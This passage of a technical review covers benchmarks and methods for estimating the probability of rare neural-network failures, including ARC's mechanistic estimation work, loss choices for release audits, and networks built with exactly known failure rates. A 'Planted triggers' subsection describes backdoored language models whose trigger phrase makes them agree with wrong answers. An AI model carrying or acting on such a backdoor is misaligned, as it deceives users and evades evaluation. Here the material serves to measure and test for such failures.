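The change of loss alone can't explain the new order. With α = 2, the 2026 loss is nearly the same as the Itakura–Saito loss of 2024, and QLD still beats search by a wide margin, averaging 7.9 on the one-layer model compared with 83,800 for ITGIS. Wu and Hilton found the same order in 2024 when they scored the corrected estimates by squared log error.

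Removing the correction probably had a large effect. In 2024, the constant b replaced the zeros from ITGIS and MHIS with plausible small probabilities. In 2026, those zeros were scored without correction. With α = 2, one zero for a target of probability 10⁻⁵ produces a loss of about 30 million, enough to add more than 100,000 to the average over 256 targets. The correction had also removed much of QLD's upward bias, but this loss penalizes overestimates so lightly that removing the correction worsened QLD's score far less.

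The code error affected QLD's search for the shortest activation vector that produces the target. Each constraint on that vector requires some quantity to be at least zero. The program should have accepted values slightly below zero to allow for rounding, but it rejected every value below a small positive number. The shortest vector lies on the boundary of the target's region, where at least one of these quantities is exactly zero, so the program rejected the correct answer. Parulekar and Liu report that fixing the error improved QLD's results, but they give no separate figure for the improvement.

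The published results therefore don't show how much of the change came from the correction and how much came from the repair. ITGIS and MHIS also kept their temperatures from the earlier comparison, which may not suit a score that penalizes zeros so heavily.

To settle the matter, someone could run the old and the repaired QLD code on every target and score both sets of estimates under each loss, with and without the correction. At 1.33 seconds per target, one pass over all 5,926 targets takes a little over two hours. The reversal between QLD and GA-AMLS needs no such experiment, because the two methods swap ranks on the same estimates when only α changes.

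### Which loss suits which decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of how many failures to expect. If the estimate is ten times too low, ten times as many failures occur as planned, while an estimate ten times too high may lead the developer to delay a safe model or spend money on unnecessary checks. The Itakura–Saito loss suits this situation fairly well because its penalty grows in proportion to the factor of an underestimate, but only slowly with the factor of an overestimate. A handful of estimates that are zero or far too low can determine the average loss, so the number of each should be reported with it.

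A symmetric loss is more informative for research on the estimators themselves, because it doesn't favor methods that err in the safe direction. Squared log error serves the same purpose and is easier to interpret, but it is also infinite when the estimate is zero.

Some uses only require comparing models, such as telling a deceptive model from a harmless one or checking whether training has made a behaviour rarer. For these, an estimate can be 50 times too high as long as it is 50 times too high for both models. A score that doesn't penalise consistent bias is appropriate here, and Wu and Hilton's fitted correction roughly achieves this. But the bias would have to be the same from one model to the next, and their correction doesn't test that because it was fitted separately for each setting.

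For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α from 3 to 6, with extra weight on the rarest targets. These settings go too far. Above α = 2, the cost of an overestimate has an upper limit of

1/((α − 1)(α − 2))

when γ = 0, however large the overestimate is. At α = 4, the limit is 1/6, and an estimate that is one third too low already costs that much. Extra weight for rare targets multiplies both costs equally. An estimator that always gave a failure probability of 1 would therefore beat one that was consistently twice too low, although its answer would be the same for every model. An auditor with such a strong aversion to underestimates would do better to set a limit on how often a method may be more than, say, ten times too low, and then choose the most accurate method that stays within it.

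## What can random networks and very small trained networks test?

The benchmark's three language models were trained in the ordinary way, and nobody knows how they compute the logits of its 5,926 targets, so researchers can't tell from a bad estimate what the estimator missed in the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers built the benchmark, now develops its methods on simpler problems, where the inputs follow an exact formula and the weights are either random or few enough to study one at a time. ARC wants a mechanistic estimate, which an algorithm deduces from a network's weights and structure instead of from sampled runs.

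### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as plain sampling. This is the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network M with parameters θ that reads two strings of bits, a context c and a random string x. An estimator G receives θ, c and a short explanation π of the network's structure. Using about as much computing time as N runs of the network, it should satisfy

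E_c[(G(θ, π, c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/N) · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

The right-hand side is the average squared error of N random samples. Without the context, there would be only one quantity to estimate, and the explanation could solve the problem trivially by containing the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example. Suppose a simple analysis of a network with n input bits predicts an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs the estimator tries. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because there is no reason yet to think the other inputs behave like those 100. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

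Random bits can represent text. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, ten bits select one token, so 300 random bits give a uniformly random text of 30 tokens. A more realistic distribution needs a generator that turns random bits into plausible prompts, and that generator then counts as part of M. For the messages people really send, we have only examples. ARC says in a 2026 overview of its research that this case raises a series of technical questions on which it has spent very little time.

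For sufficiently rare events, an estimator can match sampling, as the principle requires, without using any information about the events. If M outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, averaging N samples gives a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N. Always returning 0 gives a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/(N + 1). ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on all networks will greatly outperform it on networks with a lot of structure. Testing this for rare events requires measuring error relative to p.

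### Carrying a distribution through a network

ARC has made the most progress on wide random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function to each entry, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The inputs are n independent standard Gaussian variables, every layer has width n, and the weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n. The task is to estimate the average output of one such network over random inputs, given its weights.

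Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. It describes the distribution of each layer's activations by cumulants, a series of summary statistics. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three activations is

κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ) = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Xⱼ − μⱼ)(Xₖ − μₖ)],

which measures skewness when all three are the same activation. A Gaussian distribution has no cumulants above the second order, so the higher ones measure how far the activations are from Gaussian.

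The method starts with the input's known cumulants (means of 0, variances of 1 and 0 for all others). A weight matrix W changes the means μ to Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ to WΣWᵀ. These formulas are exact, and similar ones hold for higher-order cumulants.

The method becomes approximate at the ReLU. If a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has mean 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. The ReLU reduces the covariance between two such neurons to about a quarter of its earlier value. When the input isn't quite Gaussian, the method adds corrections for the higher cumulants up to a chosen order K and drops the rest. It repeats both steps for every layer and takes its answer from the means at the output.

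This works because the network is wide and random. Each neuron adds up n contributions with unrelated weights, so by the central limit theorem its input is close to Gaussian, and the dropped cumulants shrink as n grows. Wu and colleagues proved, for polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, that the best version of their method reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. On ReLU networks of width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. These factors refer to arithmetic operations, but in measured running time the method often did worse than sampling, which ARC attributes to unoptimised code.

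### The rare-event test

To create rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input z exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that z > 3. They used 205 random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. The probabilities vary widely because each neuron's input has its own mean and spread.

Cumulant propagation with K = 3 took about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need about six million samples to match that. Cumulant propagation beat all the baselines down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695. At still lower probabilities,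 no method did significantly better than guessing zero.

One baseline estimated the mean and variance of z from samples and assumed a Gaussian tail, much as Wu and Hilton's Gaussian Logit Difference does. A second baseline also estimated the third cumulant from samples and did better, though not as well as cumulant propagation. Cumulant propagation was therefore more accurate both because it included the third cumulant and because the value it computed from the weights was better than the sampled one.

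A short calculation explains both the gain and the eventual failure. If z has mean 0, variance 1 and a small third cumulant s, then to leading order

P(z > t) ≈ Φ(−t) + (s/6)(t² − 1)φ(t),

where φ is the Gaussian density. With s = 0.1 and t = 3, the second term raises the probability from 0.00135 to 0.00194, an increase of 44%. At t = 5 it triples the probability, from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁷. With s = −0.1 and t = 5, the formula gives a negative number. Far enough into the tail, a correction for small departures from a Gaussian is larger than the probability it corrects, and the orders that the method dropped matter too.

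The baselines did not include any of the engineers' rare-event methods, although the problem suits them. Setting g(x) = 3 − z(x) makes it an ordinary limit-state problem with 256 Gaussian inputs and a continuous function. According to Beck and Zuev's formula, multilevel splitting needs about 13,000 evaluations to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶ with 30% error. If it performed as well on these networks, it would need only about twice as much computation as cumulant propagation for a single output. However, cumulant propagation estimates all 256 outputs in one pass, while splitting would need a separate run for each. Until someone runs the comparison, cumulant propagation has shown a large advantage over plain sampling and simple extrapolation, but not over the best methods available for Gaussian inputs.

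Random networks also lack exact answers, so Wu and colleagues estimated their reference values from 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion, which is four times as many as in the language model benchmark. At a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸, an estimate from that many samples has a relative error of about 5%. But anyone can generate as many new networks as they like, which makes it hard to tune a method to the test.

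### Depth, width and training

Each layer adds some error, which the next layer carries forward. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers the mean squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. The error of plain sampling does not depend on depth in this way. With eight hidden layers at width 256, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. In narrow networks the neurons' inputs are less Gaussian, and including more orders can make the estimate worse.

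ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest in 2026 to improve on these results. Entrants estimate the average activations of random networks from their weights, within a fixed amount of computation, and may use any method, including sampling. Phase 1 used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a summary by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), describes one entry that cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77%, though its mean squared error was still about eight times that of sampling with carefully arranged inputs. Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, used wider and shallower networks to make cumulant methods more competitive. The contest scores estimates of averages, so it can show how errors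 build up with depth but not how well a method estimates a tail.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make specific higher-order cumulants much more important, so the method can't safely drop them. For example, let a and b be independent random signs, each +1 or −1, and let c = ab. Any two of the three are independent, so their covariances are all 0. An approximation that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent and give their product abc a 50% chance of being −1, when it is always +1. The third cumulant of a, b and c captures this relation, but with ten independent signs and their product, the relation first appears at the eleventh order. A layer of width 256 has 256¹¹, or about 3 × 10²⁶, cumulants of that order. Training may create such a relation between neurons because it lowers the loss, though a random network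 is very unlikely to contain one.

ARC proposes to fix this by giving the estimator advice about which cumulants to track and updating that advice at every training step. The finished weights alone may not be enough to work out the advice. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and the same might be possible for a network's weights. A test set for methods that depend on this advice would therefore have to include each network's training history.

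### A trained network with ten parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has worked mostly on the recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and must output the position of the second-largest number. The inputs are again independent standard Gaussian variables.

The smallest network ARC describes reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and ten parameters, and is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. Let Δ be the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. Δ should be positive when x₀ > x₁ and negative when x₀ < x₁.

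Because the network uses only ReLUs and no constant terms, Δ is linear within each of several sectors around the origin. In the two sectors that contain the line x₀ = x₁, it has the form

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. In the other sectors Δ always has the right sign. The network therefore changes its answer on a line of slope a₀/a₁ instead of slope 1, and it is wrong for every input between the two lines.

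Near a slope of 1, a change of 1/2,048 in the slope turns a line by half as much, 1/4,096 of a radian. The error occurs on both sides of the origin, so the two wedges together cover an angle of 1/2,048. Two independent standard Gaussian variables are equally likely to point in any direction, which makes the error rate

(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/12,900.

This is close to the measured rate, and with the exact values of a₀ and a₁ the calculation would be exact up to rounding. Plain sampling would need about 1.3 million runs to reach a 10% error.

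The result is a trained network whose failure probability is known precisely, but FORM's estimate of it is useless. The two wedges meet at the origin, so there are failing inputs arbitrarily close to it. The distance to the design point is therefore 0, and FORM gives a failure probability of 50%. This shows that Gaussian inputs and a continuous function don't guarantee a useful design point. Splitting still has a graded score to use, because the difference between the logits shrinks as x₀ and x₁ approach each other.

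Changing a few weights would produce test problems with other failure probabilities. ARC gives a handmade version of the network that is always right, in which the four weights between hidden neurons are all 1 or −1. Multiplying those four weights by 1 + δ changes the slope of the decision line to 1 + δ, which gives an error rate of about δ/2π. Setting δ to 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ makes the network fail about once in a billion inputs, if the computer stores each weight in more than the usual 32 bits. These networks would test whether a method can estimate a tiny probability from the weights, but only for one very simple way of failing.

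### Why the larger networks are harder

| Parameters | Numbers read | Error rate | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 0.008% | Essentially exact |
| 32 | 3 | 1.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 4.7% | None that matches sampling |

ARC checked every linear region of the 10-parameter network. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so this approach soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, ARC kept the work manageable by using approximate symmetries between regions.

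In a trained network with 432 parameters, ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions. One of the 16 hidden neurons approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with a maximum, which for two of them leaves out one earlier number. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are too densely connected to describe this way. ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but could not estimate the trained network's accuracy well from its partial understanding.

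ARC therefore posed an open challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network mechanistically, with no more error than sampling for the same amount of computation. Since one estimate could be close by luck, entrants can add random noise to the weights and average the squared error over many noisy versions. Readers have published partial analyses. Keane, for instance, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", but acknowledged that the analysis was incomplete. When ARC later published its overview, it still did not fully understand any non-trivial problem with this kind of structure.

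An error rate of 4.7% is also not rare, and about 200,000 runs are enough to measure it to within 1% of its value. The challenge therefore tests whether a method can follow a learned algorithm rather than whether it can estimate the probability of a rare event. A method that can't follow the algorithm in a network with 432 parameters is unlikely to follow those in a language model. However, Wu and Hilton's methods don't attempt a full account of the learned algorithm, so failing the challenge wouldn't make their estimates useless.

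### Random halfspaces and logical formulas

Two further problems from ARC have no trained weights, but are closer to language models in other respects. The first takes k random vectors v₁, …, vₖ and asks how likely it is that a random direction x satisfies vᵢ · x ≥ 0 for all of them. Each condition selects half of space, so the probability is the fraction of space where all the halves overlap. It averages 2⁻ᵏ over the random vectors, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for k = 30, and is exactly 2⁻ᵏ if the vectors are mutually perpendicular.

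The last step of a language model has the same form, with one vector wₜ − wᵢ for each rival token i that the target token t must outscore. These vectors aren't independent, since they all contain wₜ. If the token vectors were independent standard Gaussian draws, the differences would be Gaussian vectors centred on wₜ. ARC believes it has solved that case apart from some details, but it has no general solution for other correlations or for trained vectors, and real activations aren't Gaussian either.

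ARC's algorithm adds one condition at a time. It starts with the constant function 1, multiplies it by the function that is 1 where the first condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and replaces the product with the closest low-degree polynomial. It repeats the multiplication and replacement for each remaining condition, then calculates the average of the final polynomial exactly.

The second problem has discrete inputs. A random formula contains k clauses, each with three true-or-false variables, some of them negated. A clause holds if at least one of its three terms is true. The task is to estimate the probability that random values satisfy every clause. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that its methods match or beat sampling on both halfspaces and formulas, up to logarithmic factors.

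Random formulas could make a good test for rare events. If each clause uses three different variables, it fails for one of their eight combinations, so the probability that a random assignment satisfies all k clauses, averaged over formulas, is (7/8)ᵏ. With 104 clauses, that is about 9 × 10⁻⁷. With 30 variables, a computer can find the exact probability for any particular formula by checking all 2³⁰ assignments, about a billion. Splitting can use the number of unsatisfied clauses as a graded score, and methods cannot rely on Gaussian geometry. An estimator should still have to beat the constant guess (7/8)ᵏ, which requires no knowledge of the particular formula.

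ARC has also studied a small trained network that reads discrete inputs. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) analysed a model that receives k different integers between 1 and n and has learned to output the largest. All n!/(n − k)! inputs are equally likely. Wu estimated the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is not the probability of a rare event. But when n and k are small, a computer can run the model on every input, and the results also give the exact probability of any rarer mistake it makes.

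## Can a network that reads tokens have an exactly known failure probability?

If a network has finitely many equally likely inputs, its exact failure probability is the number of failing inputs divided by the total. This is difficult to compute only when there are too many inputs to try. Researchers can avoid that problem by keeping the input space small, using logic to count the failing inputs instead of running the network on each one, or building the network so that its failures follow a known rule.

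### Running every input

Trying every input works for any network, regardless of how its weights were set. There are 10⁹ possible texts of nine tokens from an alphabet of 10, and the same number of three tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. Covering either set would take fewer runs than the 2³² that Wu and Hilton used for each set of reference values, and the result would have no sampling error.

However, each further token multiplies the number of runs by the size of the alphabet. With 10⁹ equally likely texts, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ consists of a single text, so a benchmark of such events would mainly test whether a method can find that text.

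Knowing a network's structure can extend the approach. ARC describes a circuit that reads 100 bits but depends only on the first ten, which leaves 1,024 cases to check. Independent parts also help, because their probabilities can be multiplied.

A test builder can guarantee this independence by giving each of three networks its own six tokens, drawn from an alphabet of 10. Running each network on all one million of its possible inputs gives its exact failure probability, and the product of the three probabilities is the exact probability that all three networks fail together. Three million runs can therefore establish a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁸, even if each network learned its task by ordinary training.

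### Counting failing inputs by logic

In a binarised network, every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron gives a yes-or-no output. A neuron outputs yes when enough of its inputs agree with its weights, a condition that a logical formula can express. Combining all the neurons' formulas with a definition of failure gives one large formula, and a program called a model counter estimates how many inputs satisfy it. Baluta, Shen and colleagues developed this approach in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (2019).

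Their counter adds random conditions that each cut the set of failing inputs roughly in half. If n failing inputs remain after m conditions, the estimated total is n · 2ᵐ. For example, a network with 96 input bits and a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ has about 8 × 10¹⁹ failing inputs. Sixty conditions would leave around 70, few enough for a logic solver to list.

Rarer failures need fewer halvings, but Baluta and colleagues found that the number of failing inputs had little effect on running time. They tested 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters and up to 2⁹⁶ possible inputs. Their tool solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each. Ninety-six bits can encode nine tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, or 24 tokens from an alphabet of 16.

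These counts are approximate. The default settings guarantee a result within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with at least 80% confidence. Tightening the factor to 1.1 took 16 times as long in one test. The guarantee holds however rare failures are, whereas a reference value from a fixed number of random samples gets noisier as failures become rarer.

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) obtained exact counts with decision diagrams, which represent a formula as a compact chart of yes-or-no questions. The method handled networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and 784 input bits, but it counted only within a chosen region of inputs, such as the images that differ from a given image in a few pixels.

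An error in a reference value would penalise the best estimators, so it helps if others can check the count. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a counter that also produces a certificate, which a separate, formally verified program can check. The counter solved and certified 827 of 960 problems, while an exact counter finished 424. The certificates also exposed a bug in the researchers' solver. A certificate confirms that the counter ran correctly, but an unlucky choice of random conditions could still make the count wrong.

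Binarised networks can learn from data, so counting can provide reference values for trained networks. But their hidden activations take only two values, which makes them a poor test for methods such as QLD that treat activations as continuous.

### Transformers with a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) turns programs directly into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation changes the value at each position separately, and the other selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does. The compiler works out every value each step could take, turns each step into a block of weights, and arranges the blocks in layers.

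A compiled transformer has a known failure probability only if someone can calculate it for the program it was compiled from. Suppose the model fails when seven copies of token A appear in a row. One attention head could compute the share of A among the latest seven positions, and the next layer could check whether that share equals 1. A second head could then detect a positive result anywhere in the text. The share is 1 for a full run and at most 6/7 otherwise, so the small approximation errors in Tracr's numerical blocks need not change the answer.

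Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that such transformers look unlike trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero. They therefore trained new transformers to follow known programs. During training, they replaced selected activations with those from other inputs and penalised the network if its output didn't change as the program's would. They also penalised it if parts that should play no role affected the output. The collection's 86 transformers have weights distributed more like those of ordinary trained networks.

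Gupta and colleagues trained their main 16 models until these tests reached 100% on validation sets of about 4,000 to 24,000 inputs. Even if all 24,000 outputs are correct, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. That is enough for studying how a network works, but if the program's failure probability is a few in a million, it is not enough to assume that the network's is the same.

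### Planted triggers

A developer can also train a model to misbehave when a particular phrase appears. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that learns to agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". If the input distribution has a formula, the developer can calculate the exact probability of the phrase.

The probability of the misbehaviour is a different number. If the model misbehaves on a fraction s of inputs with the trigger and a fraction r of inputs without it, then

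P(failure) = P(trigger) · s + (1 − P(trigger)) · r.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that the cleanest triggers it tested on an 8-billion-parameter model had s near 94–95% and r between 0% and 18%. With a trigger probability of 10⁻⁶, even r = 0.1% would raise the failure probability to about 10⁻³. A measured r of 0% doesn't show that r is negligible unless the test covered tens of millions of inputs. The measured s also depends on the test inputs. Baluta and colleagues found that a trigger's success rate on test images could differ considerably from its rate over all images containing the trigger.

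Adding the trigger by hand avoids the leak. A builder could give a trained language model one extra output token with a very low logit and add a few neurons that raise this logit above all others when the last three tokens match a stored triple. With 1,000 equally likely tokens at each position, the model outputs the extra token with probability exactly 10⁻⁹. But the trained part of the model has no influence on the failure, so the test measures only whether a method can handle a small handmade part inside a large network.

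### A network that counts to seven

The run-of-seven rule can give an exact failure probability even when there are far too many possible inputs for a computer to try. In an illustrative example, not drawn from an existing benchmark, the input has 40 tokens, each drawn uniformly from an alphabet of 10, and the model fails if token A appears at least seven times in a row.

A finite automaton can follow this rule. It reads one token at a time and keeps only a state from a fixed list. Here the states 0 to 6 give the length of the current run of A, and state 7 means that a run of seven has already occurred.

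Let pₜ(k) be the probability of state k after t tokens, with p₀(0) = 1. Then

pₜ₊₁(0) = 0.9 · [pₜ(0) + pₜ(1) + … + pₜ(6)],

pₜ₊₁(k) = 0.1 · pₜ(k − 1), for k from 1 to 6,

pₜ₊₁(7) = pₜ(7) + 0.1 · pₜ(6).

Forty steps give p₄₀(7) = 3.07 × 10⁻⁶, although there are 10⁴⁰ possible inputs and about 3 × 10³⁴ of them fail.

A separate calculation confirms the result. A run of at least seven A's starts at the first position with probability 10⁻⁷. It starts at each of the next 33 positions with probability 0.9 × 10⁻⁷, because the token before it must not be A. These probabilities add up to 3.07 × 10⁻⁶. The sum counts texts with two separate runs twice, but this changes the answer by only about 3 × 10⁻¹².

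Three ReLU neurons are enough to implement the rule. Let aₜ be 1 if token t is A and 0 otherwise, and let all three neurons start at 0:

cₜ = ReLU(cₜ₋₁ + 40aₜ − 39),

eₜ = ReLU(cₜ₋₁ + 40aₜ − 45),

mₜ = ReLU(mₜ₋₁ + eₜ₋₁).

The neuron c holds the length of the current run. An A adds 1 to it, and any other token resets it to 0. The neuron e stays at 0 until the run reaches seven, when it becomes 1. The neuron m holds the sum of the earlier values of e. After the last token, the network gives the "alarm" output a logit of m₄₀ + e₄₀ and the "all clear" output a fixed logit of 0.5, so the alarm has the higher logit exactly when the text contains a run of seven. Rounding can't change the result because the neurons hold only whole numbers, none above 595. The network's failure probability therefore equals the rule's exactly.

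The method also works for rules other than counting. Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, describe Minsky's construction, which turns any automaton into a recurrent network with one neuron for each pair of state and token. The network here would need 80 neurons. *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines* (2025) instead builds a feedforward ReLU network whose successive layers carry out the automaton's steps.

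The tokens don't have to be independent either. If each token depends on the one before it, the recursion can track the last token together with the state, which takes at most 80 combinations. The same approach covers text that a network generates at random. Svete and Cotterell proved that recurrent language models with binary neurons can represent exactly the same distributions over text as a certain class of probabilistic automata. If such a generator has N states, a recursion with at most 8N states gives the exact probability that it writes seven A's in a row.

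In principle, the recursion also covers trained recurrent networks. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) cites a proof that ReLU recurrent networks with finite precision are equivalent to finite automata. But these automata can have too many states for the recursion to be practical, since even three neurons that store 32 bits each could have 2⁹⁶ states.

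| Route | Inputs covered | Trained networks? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running every input | A few billion | Yes | Exact |
| Approximate model counting | Up to 2⁹⁶ | Binarised only | Within a factor of 1.8, at 80% confidence |
| Decision diagrams | A region around a chosen input | Binarised only | Exact |
| Compiled program | Any number, if the program is simple enough | No | Exact, if approximation errors stay small |
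| Trigger planted by training | Any number | Yes | Exact for the trigger, not for the failure |
| Automaton | 10⁴⁰ in the example | Only with few states | Exact |

### Changing one difficulty at a time

With the run-of-seven network, a researcher can make the problem harder in one respect while keeping the rest the same. For instance, making A less common makes failure rarer without changing the network or the texts that make it fail. If A's probability at each position falls from 10% to 5%, the failure probability falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, and at 2% it is 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

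The network gives no graded signal, because its logit margin is −0.5 for every safe text, whether the longest run is zero or six. A sample of 65,536 random texts would contain a failure only about 18% of the time. To add a graded signal without changing which texts fail, replace e and m with

dₜ = ReLU(cₜ₋₁ + 40aₜ − 39 − lₜ₋₁ − dₜ₋₁),

lₜ = ReLU(lₜ₋₁ + dₜ₋₁).

The sum lₜ + dₜ is now the longest run so far. If the alarm's logit is this sum and the "all clear" logit is 6.5, the margin rises by 1 whenever the longest run grows by one token. Multilevel splitting can then use run lengths as its levels, and each level beyond two has a conditional probability of about 0.1. In an intermediate design, the alarm's logit starts rising only at a run of five, and about one random text in 3,100 shows any change.

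The number of tokens that must act together can also vary while the failure probability stays at 3.07 × 10⁻⁶, if the probability of A changes to compensate. The table below shows how this affects an importance sampler that raises the probability of A to the same value θ at every position. The sampler resembles ITGIS, which also treats positions as independent.

| Copies of A needed in a row | Original probability of A | Best θ | Draws for a 10% error |
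|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5% | 170 |
| 3 | 0.43% | 7.5% | 82,000 |
| 7 | 10% | 21% | 2 million |

Plain sampling needs 33 million draws in all three cases. The recursion also gives the sampler's variance, so these figures don't require simulation. For the last row, the recursion uses 0.1²/θ and 0.9²/(1 − θ) in place of the factors 0.1 and 0.9, and multiplies pₜ(7) by the sum of the new factors at each step. The final value for state 7 is the average squared weight. A sampler that writes seven copies of A at a random place in the text needs only about five draws, so most of the difficulty in the last row comes from treating the positions separately.

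Finally, a builder can make the rule harder to read from the weights. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant term while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The builder can also shuffle the neurons, split one neuron's work among several, or add neurons whose effects cancel. Plain sampling and MHIS, the Markov chain method, would perform as before because the logits and their gradients are the same. If a mechanistic estimate gets worse, the method must depend on how clearly the weights show the rule.

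### When a network learns the rule from examples

The rule's exact probability is no longer a usable reference value if the network learns the rule instead of having its weights set by hand. Suppose a trained network is 99.999% accurate, disagreeing with the run-of-seven rule on one random text in 100,000. Most of its errors must be false alarms, because only a fraction 3.07 × 10⁻⁶ of texts contain a run it could miss. Its failure probability therefore lies between about 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly two to four times the rule's.

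*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that good statistical performance doesn't imply that a network has learned a rule exactly. Experiments on very simple rules support this.

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to remember a single bit. Each text was a series of instructions to write, read or ignore, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After "read", the model had to give the bit most recently written. About 80% of the instructions in the training texts were "ignore". The transformers could appear perfect on new texts of this kind, but they made occasional errors when 98% or 10% of the instructions were "ignore".

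Across 10,625 transformers, only training on these unusual texts came close to removing the errors, and only 6 of 25 runs trained that way had none. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, made no errors in 100 runs. But the tests covered only a little over 300,000 predictions, so a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 10⁻⁵, and that limit is still three times the probability of a run of seven.

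For the run-of-seven rule, a researcher can check some of a trained network's errors with little computation. Working backwards through the recursion generates random failing texts in the right proportions, and the researcher can test the network on a few hundred of them to estimate how often it misses a real run. The same method can generate near misses, such as texts whose longest run is exactly six. These make up 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ of all texts, so false alarms on 1% of them would raise the failure probability by about 9%.

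False alarms on ordinary texts are harder to rule out. It takes about 10 million random texts without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that false alarms add less than 10% to the failure probability. A tiny network can easily process that many, but a rule with probability 10⁻⁹ requires about 30 billion, seven times as many as Wu and Hilton used for each set of reference values.

Another option is to turn the trained network into an automaton. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained small recurrent networks to imitate step-by-step procedures such as addition. A network trained on 25 examples of binary addition, with numbers of at most three digits, learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest they tested. They also extracted automata from trained networks and proved that the automata follow the intended procedures exactly. The proof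 for the networks themselves depends on stability assumptions that the paper supports with experiments.

A test could use the extracted automaton in place of the trained network. Its states would come from training, and its failure probability would be known exactly. But extraction may remove the small irregularities that cause a trained network's rare errors. The approach is also less suited to transformers. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) explains how recurrent networks can form an automaton during training by merging states, and notes that this explanation applies less clearly to transformers.

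### Are built networks too artificial?

A method may do well on handmade networks only because their weights are so tidy. There is some evidence that trained networks can be tidy too. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) often recovered simple programs from small trained transformers that also worked on texts longer than those in training. But these transformers learned algorithmic tasks and formal languages, and were chosen because they worked on longer texts, which already suggests a simple program. In the one-bit memory task, Liu, Ash and colleagues found attention patterns that were more complex and redundant than the task required. Their work suggests that rare errors may come from the untidy parts that a handmade network lacks.

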